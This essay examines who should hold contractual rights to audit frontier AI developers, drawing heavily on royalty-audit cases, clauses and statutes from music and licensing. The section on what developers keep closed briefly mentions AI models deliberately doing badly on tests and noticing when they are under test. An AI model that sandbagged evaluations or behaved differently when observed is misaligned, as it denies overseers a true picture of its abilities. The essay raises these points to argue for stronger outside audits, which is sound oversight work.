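# Who should hold contractual rights to audit an AI developer

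## What an audit right is and who claims one over AI developers

An audit right is a contract term or rule of law that entitles someone to inspect things another party would otherwise keep private, such as its accounts, computer systems or premises. Commercial contracts often contain one. *Audit clauses and Paddington bear*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith on two English cases, lists the common uses, and in each a payment depends on a figure that the other side reports. A firm that licenses out a character or patent for a share of the revenue checks the sales figures. A customer who pays a supplier's costs plus a margin checks the costs, and a customer who earns credits when a service misses its targets checks the performance data.

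Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, also report things that outsiders cannot check. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and publish results that everybody else mostly has to take on trust. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded a non-profit institute to press for outside audits, says in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) that no one forces the companies to work with outside experts: "They kind of write their own rules." People disagree about who should be able to force them, and the disagreement is easy to confuse because several looser kinds of scrutiny are also called audits.

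### Scrutiny without a right

Anyone with an account can put questions to a public model and study the replies, but this tests only the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Through voluntary disclosure, a developer can publish things that no user could find out, usually in a system card, the document that describes a new model's behaviour and risks. But the developer chooses what to include. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often leave out the method of an outside test and sometimes the name of the tester.

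Access by invitation looks most like an audit. A developer lets an outsider see non-public material, typically under a confidential contract written for the occasion. This can uncover real faults. British and American government institutes that tested models before release identified safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But the outsider cannot insist on access. Brundage and colleagues write that the developer can substantially influence when the work happens, what it covers and what anyone publishes about it. An evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill also has no recourse if the developer never invites them back. Even the US government has relied on developers' consent. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* describes a scheme of voluntary reviews for advanced models.

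A developer can also promise an audit without giving anyone a right to one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so has an interest in how these terms are defined, but the accord does leave them undefined.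 Tighter drafting could fix that, but the pledge would still be voluntary, and no outsider could demand the audit if a company put it off.

### Holder, auditor, payer and reader

An audit has four roles besides the auditee, the party being inspected. The holder can demand the audit and enforce that demand. The auditor carries out the inspection, the payer funds it, and the reader receives all or part of the report.

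In *Pixdene Limited v Paddington and Company Limited*, a dispute over Paddington Bear merchandise, the English judge Melissa Clarke (2022) had to separate these roles. Pixdene had a contractual claim to 10 per cent of the net merchandising income that reached Paddington and Company, the owner of the rights. One clause let "a third party auditor" inspect Paddington's records to verify that it was complying. Pixdene held this audit right, could choose the auditor and had to pay for copies, but it could not look at the documents itself. The judge reasoned that the two companies had worded the clause to keep Pixdene away from Paddington's papers while still giving it a way to check on payment. The auditor could therefore tell Pixdene whether Paddington had complied, on what basis, how much it owed and how the sum arose, but had to keep everything else confidential.

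Contracts can set these limits differently. In the other case Travers Smith discuss, a 2012 dispute over a tram operating system, the clause allowed the customer's own staff to carry out the inspection.

The holder of an audit right, the auditor, the payer and the reader of the report can be four different parties. Suppose a hospital group pays to use an AI model, and its contract lets it demand a yearly check of the developer's security. A testing laboratory does the check, and the developer pays for it because the hospital negotiated for that. The report goes to the hospital's insurer, which wants to see it before renewing the hospital's cover. Changing any one of these parties changes what the audit is worth. If the developer also chose the laboratory, the laboratory would have a reason to please it. If the report went only to the developer's board, the hospital would learn nothing from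 the audit.

Brundage and colleagues favour deep audits, but they propose that only boards, executives and in some cases regulators see the full report. Other outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version.

### Why a contract matters

A private company has no general duty to open its files to outsiders. A government can create such a duty by legislation, but everyone else needs the company's agreement. HSF Kramer's *Privity of contract and third parties* explains that under the doctrine of privity, only the parties to a contract may enforce its terms. This doctrine comes from the common law, the judge-made law that England and the United States share in outline. The official notes to the *Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999*, which later relaxed the English rule, explain that an outsider had no right to sue even if the parties had made the contract to benefit that outsider.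 Traditionally, anyone suing on a promise must also have given consideration for it, meaning something of value in exchange, according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press.

A bank that pays to use a model easily meets both requirements, because it is a party to the contract and provides payment. It can ask for an audit clause as part of what it pays for. An investor can do the same with capital. An independent evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or examines developers and is neither their customer nor a government body, has much less to offer. It could probably satisfy the rule on consideration by offering free testing or a promise of confidentiality. But the developer can do without either, so it has little reason to grant a right when inviting the evaluator in would serve it just as well.

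One way for two contracting parties to bring in a third is to name it as auditor, as Pixdene and Paddington did, but the audit right stays with the holder. When the two companies disagreed over the scope of an audit planned in 2019, Pixdene sued, and the auditor it had appointed was not a party to the case. An evaluator appointed this way depends on the holder being willing to defend its access.

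The stronger way is to give the third party its own claim. Under the UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a third party may enforce a term if the contract expressly says so. It may also enforce a term that purports to benefit it, unless the contract shows that the parties did not intend this. The contract must identify the third party by name, class or description, but the third party need not exist when the parties sign. A cloud company and a developer could therefore agree that any evaluator with a certain accreditation may inspect the developer's security records, and an evaluator founded three years later could rely on the clause without giving anything in return.

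The beneficiary also gets the remedies that a party would have, including specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promises. This remedy matters most for an audit because the loss from an inspection that did not happen is hard to value in money. Travers Smith report that the court in the tram case ordered performance because damages would clearly have been inadequate.

The Act lets the signatories include a clause that keeps their power to cancel or change the outsider's right, so the right may last only as long as they want it to. Without such a clause, they generally lose that power once the outsider has told the promising party that it assents to the audit term, or has relied on the term in a way that the promising party knew of or should have foreseen. Somebody also has to bargain for the right, and a customer with enough leverage to win an audit clause would have to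 use some of it to get a right for an organisation that is not paying. The Act covers only the law of England and Wales and of Northern Ireland. Most of the leading developers are American, and a contract under the law of an American state would have to meet that state's own rules on beneficiaries.

### What a frontier developer keeps closed

The case for an audit right depends on how much outsiders cannot learn without one. Companies differ in what they publish, and some release their models' weights for anyone to download. When a developer does not release its weights, the main things outsiders cannot access are:

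| What the developer holds | What it is | What an inspection could help to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves | Whether the model on sale is the one that the developer tested |
| Training data | The text and other material from which the model learned | Whether test questions, or dangerous material, were in it |
| Raw reasoning text | The working that a model writes out before it answers, also called its chain of thought | Whether the model noticed that it was under test |
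| Logs | Records of what users asked and what the model did | How often safeguards failed in real use |
| Internal deployments | Models that staff use before, or without, any public release | What the strongest systems do, and with what permissions |
| Security practices | Controls on who can reach the weights and the company's systems | Whether a thief or an insider could copy a model |
| Governance records | Risk assessments, minutes and approvals | Who approved a release, and over what objections |

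Testing the public product reveals almost none of this. An auditor may need anything from inputs and outputs alone to the model's weights, depending on the claim being examined. Brundage and colleagues expect the non-public part to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or for selected customers. They also expect more capable systems to be more likely to do badly on tests deliberately, which outputs alone may not reveal. Some of the secrecy is legitimate. Companies already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and publishing those details would help people who want to make them. This is a reason to let auditors inspect such information under a duty of confidence, rather than publishing it or withholding it from everyone outside the company.

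### How far royalties are a guide

Royalty contracts have a long record of audits, while AI has very little. The two are alike in an important way, because in both cases one side keeps the records on which the other side's claim depends. Without the audit clause, Clarke observed, Pixdene would have had "no way of verifying" that Paddington had paid what it owed. Paddington also had wide freedom to decide which deductions to make before calculating Pixdene's tenth, so even an honest calculation could depend on choices Pixdene never saw. A developer that announces a model has passed its safety tests is in much the same position as Paddington, since it chose the tests, ran them and kept the results.

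An auditor can calculate a royalty shortfall from the payer's books, and the payer can then pay it, but a safety failure may be impossible to quantify or to remedy with money. If someone steals a model's weights, payment won't bring the copies back, and there is no agreed figure for the harm that a misused model might do. Brundage and colleagues call the risks of frontier AI novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised, and report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

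Royalty auditors also have a clearer standard to apply. An accountant can test a set of books against the 10 per cent in Pixdene's contract, whereas an AI auditor needs safety standards that are still being developed. The judge held that the Paddington clause did not let an auditor reopen a period that an earlier audit had covered, which makes sense because past accounts do not change. That limit would make much less sense for a model that its developer keeps updating, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. An underpaid royalty owner has also signed the contract and can sue on it, while many of the people whom an AI system might injure have no contract with anyone involved. Royalty practice is therefore good evidence of how companies grant, limit and resist inspection, but poor evidence of what an audit can put right afterwards.

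### Who claims the right

There are four competing positions on who should hold the right to audit an AI developer. The first would give it to independent evaluators, who have the technical skill and no purchase from the developer to protect. The second would give it to customers and other contract partners, such as insurers and investors, who can make inspection a condition of doing business. The third would give it to governments, which can compel access by law and act for people who have no contract with the developer. The fourth would let the developer choose and hire its own auditor, much as companies hire accountants to examine their books. Most developers' current commitments fit this last position.

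## How royalty audits work and what they have found

A royalty audit starts from a statement that the payer writes. A record company, or a manufacturer using somebody else's patent, works out what it owes for the past few months and sends the royalty owner a total with some supporting figures. The owner can check the arithmetic but needs an audit to check the sales ledger behind it.

### From the statement to the settlement

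*Hollywood Accounting*, a guide by the law firm AGG for people who make films, books and music, contains a sample audit clause. AGG wrote it from the artist's side, so it omits restrictions that some real contracts impose. The studio must send a statement within ninety days of the end of June and of December. The artist then has two years to request the records behind it, with five days' written notice, and may have a lawyer or accountant "chosen solely by Artist" inspect them once that person has signed a confidentiality agreement. The records include "general ledgers, contracts, and internal spreadsheets used to calculate payments". The studio must promptly pay any shortfall the inspection finds. If the shortfall is above the cost-shifting threshold, which this clause sets at 5 per cent of the payment, the studio must also repay the artist's reasonable audit costs.

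An owner with hundreds of licences has to choose which ones to inspect. The University of California (2023), which licenses its researchers' inventions to companies, first looks for warning signs, such as sales that climb while royalties stay flat, or large, vaguely described deductions. Staff then do a desk audit, comparing the licence with whatever information they can find, if possible without contacting the licensee. A desk audit costs about $3,000, and the university's outside consultants have found that roughly half turn up enough to justify a full audit.

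In a full audit, the auditor meets the licensee to learn which products the licence covers and how the accounts record them. The auditor then requests the underlying records, recalculates the royalty under the contract and compares the result with what the licensee paid. The university puts the average cost at $40,000 to $60,000. In 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Auditors Put New Spin on Revolt Over Royalties* gave $50,000 as the typical cost for musicians. An artist whose label has held back $30,000 would therefore lose money on an audit unless somebody else paid for it.

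Recalculation shows when a payer has applied the wrong rate to recorded sales, but not when sales were left out of the books. To find missing sales, an auditor needs a count made by someone else. The singer Meat Loaf suspected throughout the 1980s that his album *Bat Out of Hell* was selling better than his record company acknowledged. In 1991 an independent service called SoundScan began tabulating sales in shops, and the album, by then 14 years old, appeared in the top 50 of the first chart that Billboard published from the new data. By 1993 SoundScan had counted 3 million American sales. Meat Loaf sued, claiming an estimated $14 million, and settled for nearly $10 million, according to sources cited by the Los Angeles Times.

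A label's manufacturing records would also provide a check, because a factory has to press every disc the label sells. Fred Wolinsky, an accountant who had audited record companies hundreds of times, confirmed to a California Senate hearing in July 2002 that the labels would not release these records (Rapattoni 2002, *Record Firms' 'Thievery' Alleged*). Steve Marenberg, a lawyer for the industry, answered that the figures would only cause more acrimony, since artists would start to question how many copies the label had given away. Artists probably would have questioned this with some reason, because labels deducted promotional giveaways before they paid royalties.

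An AI developer's auditors could check only some of its figures against an outside source. Anyone can rerun a published test on a public model and compare the scores. But few outsiders would know how a developer's staff use an unreleased model, so an audit of internal use would depend almost entirely on the developer's own logs.

The auditor's findings become a claim, which the two sides then negotiate or take to court. The country singer Merle Haggard told the Los Angeles Times that when his auditor caught a label holding back hundreds of thousands of dollars, the label would offer him half, without interest, after keeping the money for five years. If that were the usual outcome, a label would lose nothing by underpaying, because it would keep everything it withheld from artists who never audited and half of what it withheld from those who did. Indiana Daily Student's *Musicians say unfair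 contracts punish them* (2002) quotes Simon Renshaw, who managed several acts, summarizing the system as "catch me if you can". Renshaw told another California hearing that artists could not easily leave, because under the contracts a failure to pay royalties was not a material breach, the kind serious enough to end a contract.

The labels denied cheating anyone and attributed their errors to accident and honest disagreement over contracts. Chuck Ciongoli of Universal Music told the same hearing that artists often used audits as a tactic to renegotiate. Auditors admitted to the Los Angeles Times that some in their trade submitted inflated claims. When a claim settles for half, it is therefore hard for an outsider to tell whether the label kept half of what it owed or the auditor asked for twice the real debt.

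### How often audits find a shortfall

The best-known figures come from Invotex, an American firm that carried out royalty audits for owners of patents, trademarks and other intellectual property. Stewart and Byrd (2007), in *The Significance of Underreported Royalties*, reported for the firm that 80 per cent of licences had underreported royalties. By the end of 2010 Invotex's cumulative figure had reached 88 per cent, according to a presentation by the law firm Venable (2011), which also shows how large the shortfalls were:

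| Unreported royalties, as a percentage of the royalties reported | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| None (correctly reported) | 12% |
| 1–5% | 27% |
| 6–10% | 10% |
| 11–24% | 12% |
| 25–49% | 9% |
| 50–99% | 5% |
| More than 100% | 25% |

In a quarter of the cases, the licensee had reported less than half of what it owed, but the most common result was an error of 5 per cent or less. In about four in ten cases, the owner found either an error that small or nothing wrong, and under a clause like AGG's it would generally have had to pay for the audit.

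These percentages describe audited licences, which are not a random sample of all licences. Owners pay for an audit when they suspect a shortfall or when a lot of money is at stake, and the University of California screens its licensees to find such cases. In music, *Protecting Record Producer's Interest In Music-Royalty Audit Scenarios* (Castle, 2003) observes that successful records attract audits, and that few companies could ship so many copies without making a mistake. Invotex also sold audits, so it had a commercial interest in the findings. Its figures are good evidence that an owner who suspects underpayment is usually right, though the amount may be small, but they don't show how many unaudited licences are underpaid.

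The errors that royalty audits find seem mostly to favour the companies paying the royalties. Wayne Coleman, an accountant who said he had conducted thousands of royalty audits over thirty years, told the Los Angeles Times that he could recall only one in which the artist owed the company money. Artists who suspect underpayment will find more shortfalls than average, but they know little about the books before an audit, so innocent mistakes should sometimes have gone in their favour. Coleman's clients hired him to look for money due to them, which probably accounts for some of the imbalance. An audit also can't recover a deduction the artist agreed to. Phil Ames, who had audited royalties for three decades, said that most of the problems he found were "contractually permissible".

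Auditors at the California hearings alleged that every royalty statement under-reported what the artist was due, according to a summary by Kevin Murray, the state senator who chaired the inquiry. Blogcritics' *Murray Digs In* quotes the summary, in which Murray added that representatives of all five major record groups denied any wrongdoing. The auditors could not have known that every statement was wrong, since they had seen only those that their clients paid them to check. Cary Sherman, president of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body, complained of "trial by anecdote", according to the Indiana Daily Student. His objection to the sample was fair, but only the labels could have supplied a better one, because they kept the books for every artist. AI developers are in the same position when they object that outside critics generalise from a few bad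 cases.

An owner may not use an audit right much even when it is profitable. Over 14 years, the University of California's audits identified about $6.6 million in underpayments at a net cost of $591,000, or roughly $11 for every dollar spent. Yet most of its campuses did not monitor their licensees systematically, because they lacked the staff. The central office paid for the audits and was not reimbursed even when they uncovered more royalties, so each audit took money from its other work. Customers with audit rights over an AI developer could easily neglect them for the same reason, particularly if one department would pay for the inspection and a different one is worried about the model.

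### An audit that went to court

A dispute over the rapper Eminem's recordings shows that an audit finding may not lead directly to payment. F.B.T. Productions signed Eminem in 1995 and in 1998 transferred his exclusive recording services to Aftermath Records, part-owned by Universal, in return for royalties. According to the law firm McPherson LLP, the 1998 contract set two rates. F.B.T. would receive between 12 and 20 per cent of the adjusted retail price of records sold "through normal retail channels", and 50 per cent of Aftermath's net receipts when Aftermath licensed recordings to other companies to make and sell records or "for any other uses". The parties never discussed either provision while negotiating.

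Neither provision mentioned downloads, which went on sale a few years later. Universal agreed in 2002 to supply Apple's iTunes store, and Aftermath paid F.B.T. the lower rate on what Apple sold. Around the same time, Universal rewrote its standard contract to treat downloads as ordinary sales and offered existing artists an amendment on download royalties. Eminem and F.B.T. did not accept it. McPherson LLP takes this part of its account from F.B.T.'s own appeal brief, but if the brief is accurate, Universal had noticed that the old wording could be disputed.

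F.B.T. received royalty statements that included the downloads and did not object. In 2006, F.B.T. and Eminem commissioned an audit, which found that Aftermath was applying the lower rate to downloads and ringtones. The central dispute was over which of the two provisions governed a download, not over hidden sales, and an accountant could not settle it by inspecting the books.

F.B.T. acted on its audit by suing, seeking $1.3 million according to the music magazine XXL. The trial judge thought the contract could reasonably be read either way and left the question to a jury, which sided with Aftermath in March 2009. Gutierrez (2009), in *F.B. T. Productions, LLC et al v. Aftermath Records et al*, then ordered F.B.T. to pay $2.43 million towards its opponents' legal fees. F.B.T. won $159,332 on a separate complaint that Aftermath had misallocated expenses between F.B.T. and Eminem. After interest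 and both sides' costs, the judgment left F.B.T. owing about $2.25 million.

An appeals court reversed the result the next year. In *F.B.T. Productions, LLC v. Aftermath Records*, Silverman (2010) held that because the 50 per cent provision began with "notwithstanding", the higher rate applied even if a transaction arguably fell under both provisions. The judge then found that Aftermath had licensed the recordings, not sold them, because it let Apple and the phone companies use them while keeping ownership of the files and taking recurring payments that depended on the number of downloads. F.B.T. was therefore entitled to half. The court also cancelled the award of legal fees.

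Aftermath had argued that F.B.T.'s silence between 2003 and 2006 showed that it accepted the lower rate. Silverman rejected this because F.B.T. had "no obligation to audit" any sooner. The ruling protects a holder who is slow to audit, although most contracts set a deadline for requesting an audit. It also means a payer can't treat a statement as approved merely because the recipient hasn't challenged it.

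The court sent the case back for further proceedings, but the parties settled on 29 October 2012, as Bishop (2012) reported in *Eminem's Former Label Ends Download Royalty Row With UMG*. The settlement came six years after the audit and avoided a trial over damages due the following spring. Techdirt's *Universal Music Settles Key Fight Over Eminem Royalties… With Secret Agreement* points out that the trial would have exposed a good deal about Universal's accounting, and guesses that Universal paid heavily to avoid it. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot check this. Other artists with similar contracts could use the published ruling on downloads, but they learned nothing about the accounts.

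A safety audit could produce the same kind of dispute. An auditor might establish which tests a developer ran before releasing a model, but the developer and its customer might still disagree about whether those tests were the "appropriate evaluation" that their contract required. The audit would help by giving them an agreed set of facts, but someone else would need to decide whether the tests met the contract's requirement.

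### California rewrites the artists' clauses

Most of the musicians who complained to the California Senate already had audit rights, but they said the rights were weak and that bargaining could not improve them. One member of the Eagles told the September 2002 hearing that the band had been auditing its labels almost continuously since 1975. Another, Don Henley, said that the contracts were the same at every major label, so "you can't shop around and get a better deal".

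Murray responded with the Recording Industry Accounting Practices Act, which the legislature passed in 2004 and took effect on 1 January 2005. It applies "notwithstanding any provision" of the recording contract, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. An artist may audit the label once a year, choose any qualified royalty auditor and agree to pay that auditor a share of what the audit recovers. The artist can't audit the same royalty period twice, and must request an audit within three years of the period's end. Before the Act, contracts usually set that limit at one or two years, according to Kellogg (2004) in *Royalty Audit Law Takes Effect In California*.

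The Act also lets one auditor examine a label's books for several artists at once, which record contracts had prevented. This should make each audit cheaper, because an auditor who has learned a label's accounting system for one client can reuse that knowledge for the next. It is still not a pooled audit, in which several holders share both the cost and the findings. Without consent from those whose information is confidential, the auditor may tell each artist only what directly concerns that artist's own contract. An auditor who found the same faulty deduction in forty artists' accounts could not, without that consent, tell any of them that the others were affected.

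Murray's original bill would also have imposed a fiduciary duty on the labels, a legal duty to put the artist's interests first when accounting for royalties. Labels that routinely underreported would have had to pay triple damages and the artist's legal fees. Kellogg reports that both proposals were dropped after vigorous opposition from the RIAA. Stereophile's *Music Notes* describes the revised bill as the product of talks between the RIAA, a performers' union and legislators. The Act kept the provision for access to the books but did not add a penalty for underreporting, although Henley had told the hearing, "There's no penalty for negligent underreporting."

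Kellogg saw two further gaps in the Act. It did not expressly forbid artists to waive its protections, so labels could ask them to. It also covered only people whose own contract entitled them to royalties for work on a recording, so a producer hired by the artist's company rather than the label might have no right to audit. Where the Act did apply, the individual artist held the right and had to decide to audit, find an auditor and pursue whatever the auditor found.

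### Collecting bodies that audit for everyone

Individual audits would be impractical for satellite and internet radio, where one service may play recordings by thousands of artists and owe most of them very little. American law gives such services an automatic licence at rates set by a federal body, the Copyright Royalty Board. The services pay SoundExchange, a non-profit organisation that passes the money on to artists and labels. Federal regulations let SoundExchange audit the services.

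Exercising this right takes very little paperwork. *Notice of Intent to Audit SiriusXM for CY 2022, 2023 and 2024* (Beiter, 2025) informed the Board on 12 December 2025 that SoundExchange would audit the broadcaster Sirius XM for those three years. The letter cites the regulations, names the auditing firm and records that Sirius XM has received a copy. SoundExchange did not have to bargain for the audit or ask permission, and no artist had to pay $50,000 up front.

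However, SoundExchange may not be able to sue over what it finds. In 2023 it sued Sirius XM for $150 million in royalties, alleging that the company had bundled its satellite and streaming services in a way that reduced the revenue on which it owed royalties. An audit by Adeptus Partners supported the claim, according to Radio Ink's *Judge Strips SoundExchange of Legal Power to Enforce Royalties*. In August 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed the case without considering whether Sirius XM had underpaid. According to Loeb & Loeb's *SoundExchange Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025), she reasoned that the statute mentions "enforcement" only once, alongside negotiation and arbitration, and never expressly authorises SoundExchange to sue. She concluded that Congress knew how to grant that power, because the next section of the same Act gives "legal enforcement" authority to another collecting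 body, the Mechanical Licensing Collective. SoundExchange argued that the system would be unworkable if it could not sue, but the judge said she had no power to rewrite the statute.

SoundExchange appealed, and by September 2025 it put the cumulative underpayment at over $400 million, according to Complete Music Update's *SoundExchange appeals ruling that says it can’t file lawsuits* (2025). That December, a judge in California paused SoundExchange's claim for more than $3 million against the speaker maker Sonos until the appeal was decided, Bloomberg Law's *Sonos Gets SoundExchange Royalty Suit Pause for Sirius XM Appeal* (2025) reports. Wood (2026), in *Chopped and Screwed*, argues that denying SoundExchange effective means of enforcement undermines the bargain that made automatic licences feasible. This is a strong argument for changing the statute, because a company has much less reason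 to settle when it knows its auditor's client can't sue. The new audit of Sirius XM began with SoundExchange unable to sue.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects streaming royalties for songwriters and music publishers, can audit the streaming services and sue them. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 lets songwriters audit only the Collective, not the services, to check whether it has paid them correctly. In The Trichordist's *Inside Royalty Audits with Keith Bernstein*, the music lawyer Chris Castle objects that the songwriter bears the cost of such an audit however large the underpayment, and that the auditor must show the Collective the final report before the client sees it. He adds that the services pay the Collective's salaries. When he wrote, one publisher, Bridgeport Music, had given notice of what he believed was the first audit of the Collective, and he knew of no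 audit of a service by the Collective.

Castle campaigns for songwriters and has criticized the Act since it was drafted, but the problem he describes is real. A songwriter who suspects that a streaming service is undercounting plays has to rely on the Collective to investigate. If AI customers handed their audit rights to a joint body, they would gain an expert auditor that none of them could afford alone. They would also need to keep a way to force that body to act, or to inspect the developer themselves if it did not.

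## How audit clauses are negotiated and narrowed

The two parties to an audit clause want opposite things from almost every term. Travers Smith advise a party that expects to audit to define the purpose widely, give examples of the documents it may want and secure the right to take copies away. They advise a party that expects to be audited to define the purpose as narrowly as possible, admit only an outside auditor who reports conclusions, and consider excluding some documents altogether. Most of the resulting limits are easy to defend individually, but they compound, so several modest limits can leave the holder of the right able to audit very little.

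### Deadlines

A look-back period sets how far back an auditor may look. A deadline for objecting, which American lawyers call an incontestability clause, is harsher because once it passes, the payer's figures bind the other side even if they are wrong. Payers want these limits so they can close their books and throw away old records. Holders of audit rights reply that they can't object to an error they haven't found.

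American courts generally enforce contractual deadlines for disputing royalty statements. The Allman Brothers Band sued its label over royalties for 2000 to 2003 under a contract that made each statement binding unless the band objected in writing, with reasons, within two years. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Audit Clause Sinks Allman Brothers' Royalty Claims* (2008), the court held that the clause barred the claims on all but one of the six statements in dispute. A separate clause gave the band three years to sue, and the court enforced that too. Loeb & Loeb's *Allman et al. v. UMG Recordings et al* (2008) reports that the court said other courts had repeatedly upheld such clauses.

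Because an objection must give reasons, the deadline for objecting is in practice the deadline for finishing an audit, and the audited company can influence how long the audit takes. In the California Court of Appeal's *Wind Dancer Production Group v. Walt Disney Pictures* (2017), the producers of the sitcom *Home Improvement* were entitled to 75 per cent of its net profits. Disney sent them quarterly summary statements. They had 24 months to object "in specific detail" and six more months to sue, and they could examine the books once in any 12 months, for up to 60 days.

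The producers presented evidence that Disney allowed only one audit at a time and queued the rest. When they requested their fourth audit, Disney took ten months to send the confidentiality agreement the auditors needed to start. The auditors reported 25 months after the request and listed eight of their 11 possible claims as "undetermined" because they were still waiting for documents. The producers sent Disney their objections in July 2008, more than two years after that report. They said Disney had orally agreed to extend the deadline. Disney rejected the objections as late, although it had never relied on the deadline in the disputes over the first three audits.

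The court upheld the deadline and refused to count it from the day the producers discovered an error, because they were experienced and their lawyers and agents had negotiated the clause. In an earlier case, it had refused to hold ordinary home buyers to a one-year limit in a home inspector's contract. It still overturned the judgment for Disney, because a jury might find that Disney had agreed to extra time or had led the producers to delay. It added that Disney had a duty to let the producers use their audit right in a way that allowed them to meet the 60-day and 24-month limits.

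The producers had to litigate for a protection that a sentence in the contract could have given them. If a bank has six months to challenge an AI developer's safety report, the contract should also set a deadline for the developer to hand over the logs, and should pause the six-month period while the logs are overdue.

### Frequency and excluded records

Auditees usually ask for no more than one audit a year. In software licensing, where vendors audit their customers, ACC Docket's *Software License Non-Compliance and Audits* advises customers to allow an audit only once every 12 to 36 months. It also recommends at least 30 days to respond, 60 more to prepare, and a limit of 30 to 45 days on the audit itself. An audit takes staff away from their work, and a business may reasonably refuse one while it closes its annual accounts.

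A royalty owner loses little by waiting for the next audit if the look-back period is longer than the gap between audits, because last year's ledger will still be there. A yearly inspection of an AI developer, however, could miss a model that the developer released and withdrew between visits. Long notice also gives an auditee time to tidy up what the auditor will inspect, which matters more for security practices than for old invoices.

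Excluding records can do more damage than delaying access to them. Suppose an audit clause covers only a record label's own books, and the label sells abroad through a licensee. The auditor can confirm that the label paid an artist the right share of the $100,000 it received from France. But if the French licensee should have sent $150,000, the label's ledger may not show the shortfall. The same problem can arise within a single corporate group when sales go through an affiliate. The record labels' refusal to release manufacturing data prevented another check for missing income.

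Companies have a better reason to withhold their contracts with third parties, who never agreed to an inspection and may have insisted on secrecy. But without those contracts an auditor often can't tell whether a price was fair. The *Home Improvement* producers alleged that Disney had licensed the series in New York for less than its market value. Disney's books could record such a fee accurately without showing whether it was too low, so an auditor testing the allegation would want to know what comparable programmes had earned.

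### The auditor, the copies and the report

Auditees commonly ask, with some reason, for an independent auditor, and sometimes for a veto over the choice. ACC Docket reports that litigation revealed that some software vendors' "compliance" staff answered to the sales department or earned bonuses from what they found, which arguably made them undisclosed salespeople. It also advises customers to refuse auditors who take a percentage of any underpayment, because they gain from finding a larger one. But a musician who cannot pay in advance may only be able to afford an auditor paid from the proceeds, which California's 2004 Act allows.

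An auditee can also use a requirement of independence to veto the holder's choice of auditor. In one software case, a customer argued that a Big Four accounting firm was not independent because the vendor gave it so much audit work. An auditee could make the same objection to almost any specialist who regularly acts for artists, and the holder would then have to choose between a neutral generalist and no audit. The parties could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on a list of acceptable firms when they sign.

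A ban on copying protects trade secrets from a careless auditor. It also forces the auditor to work from notes, which leaves the holder of the audit right with weaker evidence if the auditee later disputes a finding. Confidentiality terms limit who can learn the result. The model clause in ACC Docket lets a party reveal audit findings only when it needs to enforce the contract or when the law compels it. This is acceptable to a royalty owner, because the money in dispute is owed to it. Under the same clause, a hospital whose auditor found that an AI model's safeguards were failing could not warn the other hospitals using the model.

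### Who pays, and what is left

The holder normally pays for the audit, but the cost shifts to the payer if the shortfall exceeds a threshold, for which ACC Docket gives 5 per cent as an example. Payers argue that a holder who risks nothing will audit on a whim. Holders answer that they would not need an auditor if the figures were right. A threshold discourages trivial audits, but it also lets a payer underpay by slightly less than the threshold every year without ever having to pay for an audit.

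In a hypothetical example of how the limits combine, a patent owner is due $2 million a year in royalties, the licensee underpays by 8 per cent for six years, and the owner then audits.

| What happens | Amount left to the owner |
| --- | --- |
| The licensee underpays for six years | $960,000 lost |
| The contract lets the auditor go back only three years | $480,000 |
| A third of the relevant records are closed, so the auditor can't prove that part | $320,000 |
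| The two sides settle at half | $160,000 |
| The owner pays the $120,000 audit bill, because 8 per cent is below a 10 per cent threshold | $40,000 |

The owner recovers about 4 per cent of its loss, and the licensee keeps $800,000. This is partly the owner's fault, because auditing every three years would have covered all six years of records, although two audits on these terms would still have left it with only $80,000. With a one-year look-back, the owner would settle for about $53,000 and lose $67,000 on the audit, so a well-advised owner would not audit.

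Lowering the threshold to 5 per cent should leave the owner with the full $160,000 settlement, but that depends on which shortfall the clause measures. Royalties due over the three open years were $6 million. The provable shortfall is 5.3 per cent of that, but the settlement is only 2.7 per cent, so a licensee could argue that the agreed shortfall never reached the threshold. The owner needs a clause that applies the threshold to the auditor's figure, and it should not sign a settlement that leaves out the audit bill.

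These sums are for a claim that produces money. A customer that audits an AI developer's safety practices may recover nothing, and would then have to pay the full $120,000 itself.

### What bargaining power buys

A record company pays for a recording before anyone knows whether it will sell. The University of Oregon's *The Record Contract* explains that the company demands assurances in exchange for this risk, and a new artist has little power to resist. Bob Marley's contracts with Island Records changed as his career developed. The American judge Denise Cote writes in *Fifty-Six Hope Road Music Ltd. v. UMG Recordings, Inc* that the 1972 contract gave Marley and two other artists 12 months to object to a royalty statement. Two albums later, in 1974, Island agreed to three years, and the 1975 and 1983 contracts kept that period. Cote does not say why Island agreed, but the 1974 contract also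 stopped Island from recovering the cost of its own studios from royalties, which suggests that Marley's side was in a stronger position. In the same contract, however, Island gained the power to reject an album that it thought would not sell.

After Marley's death, the owner of the rights obtained a much more ambitious term. Under an agreement dated from 1992, royalties on newly invented formats would follow the average rate the parent company used for its ten best-selling English-language artists. This tied the heirs' royalties to what the biggest stars could negotiate. But anyone checking the calculation would need to know the terms of those ten artists' contracts, which payers try to keep out of audits.

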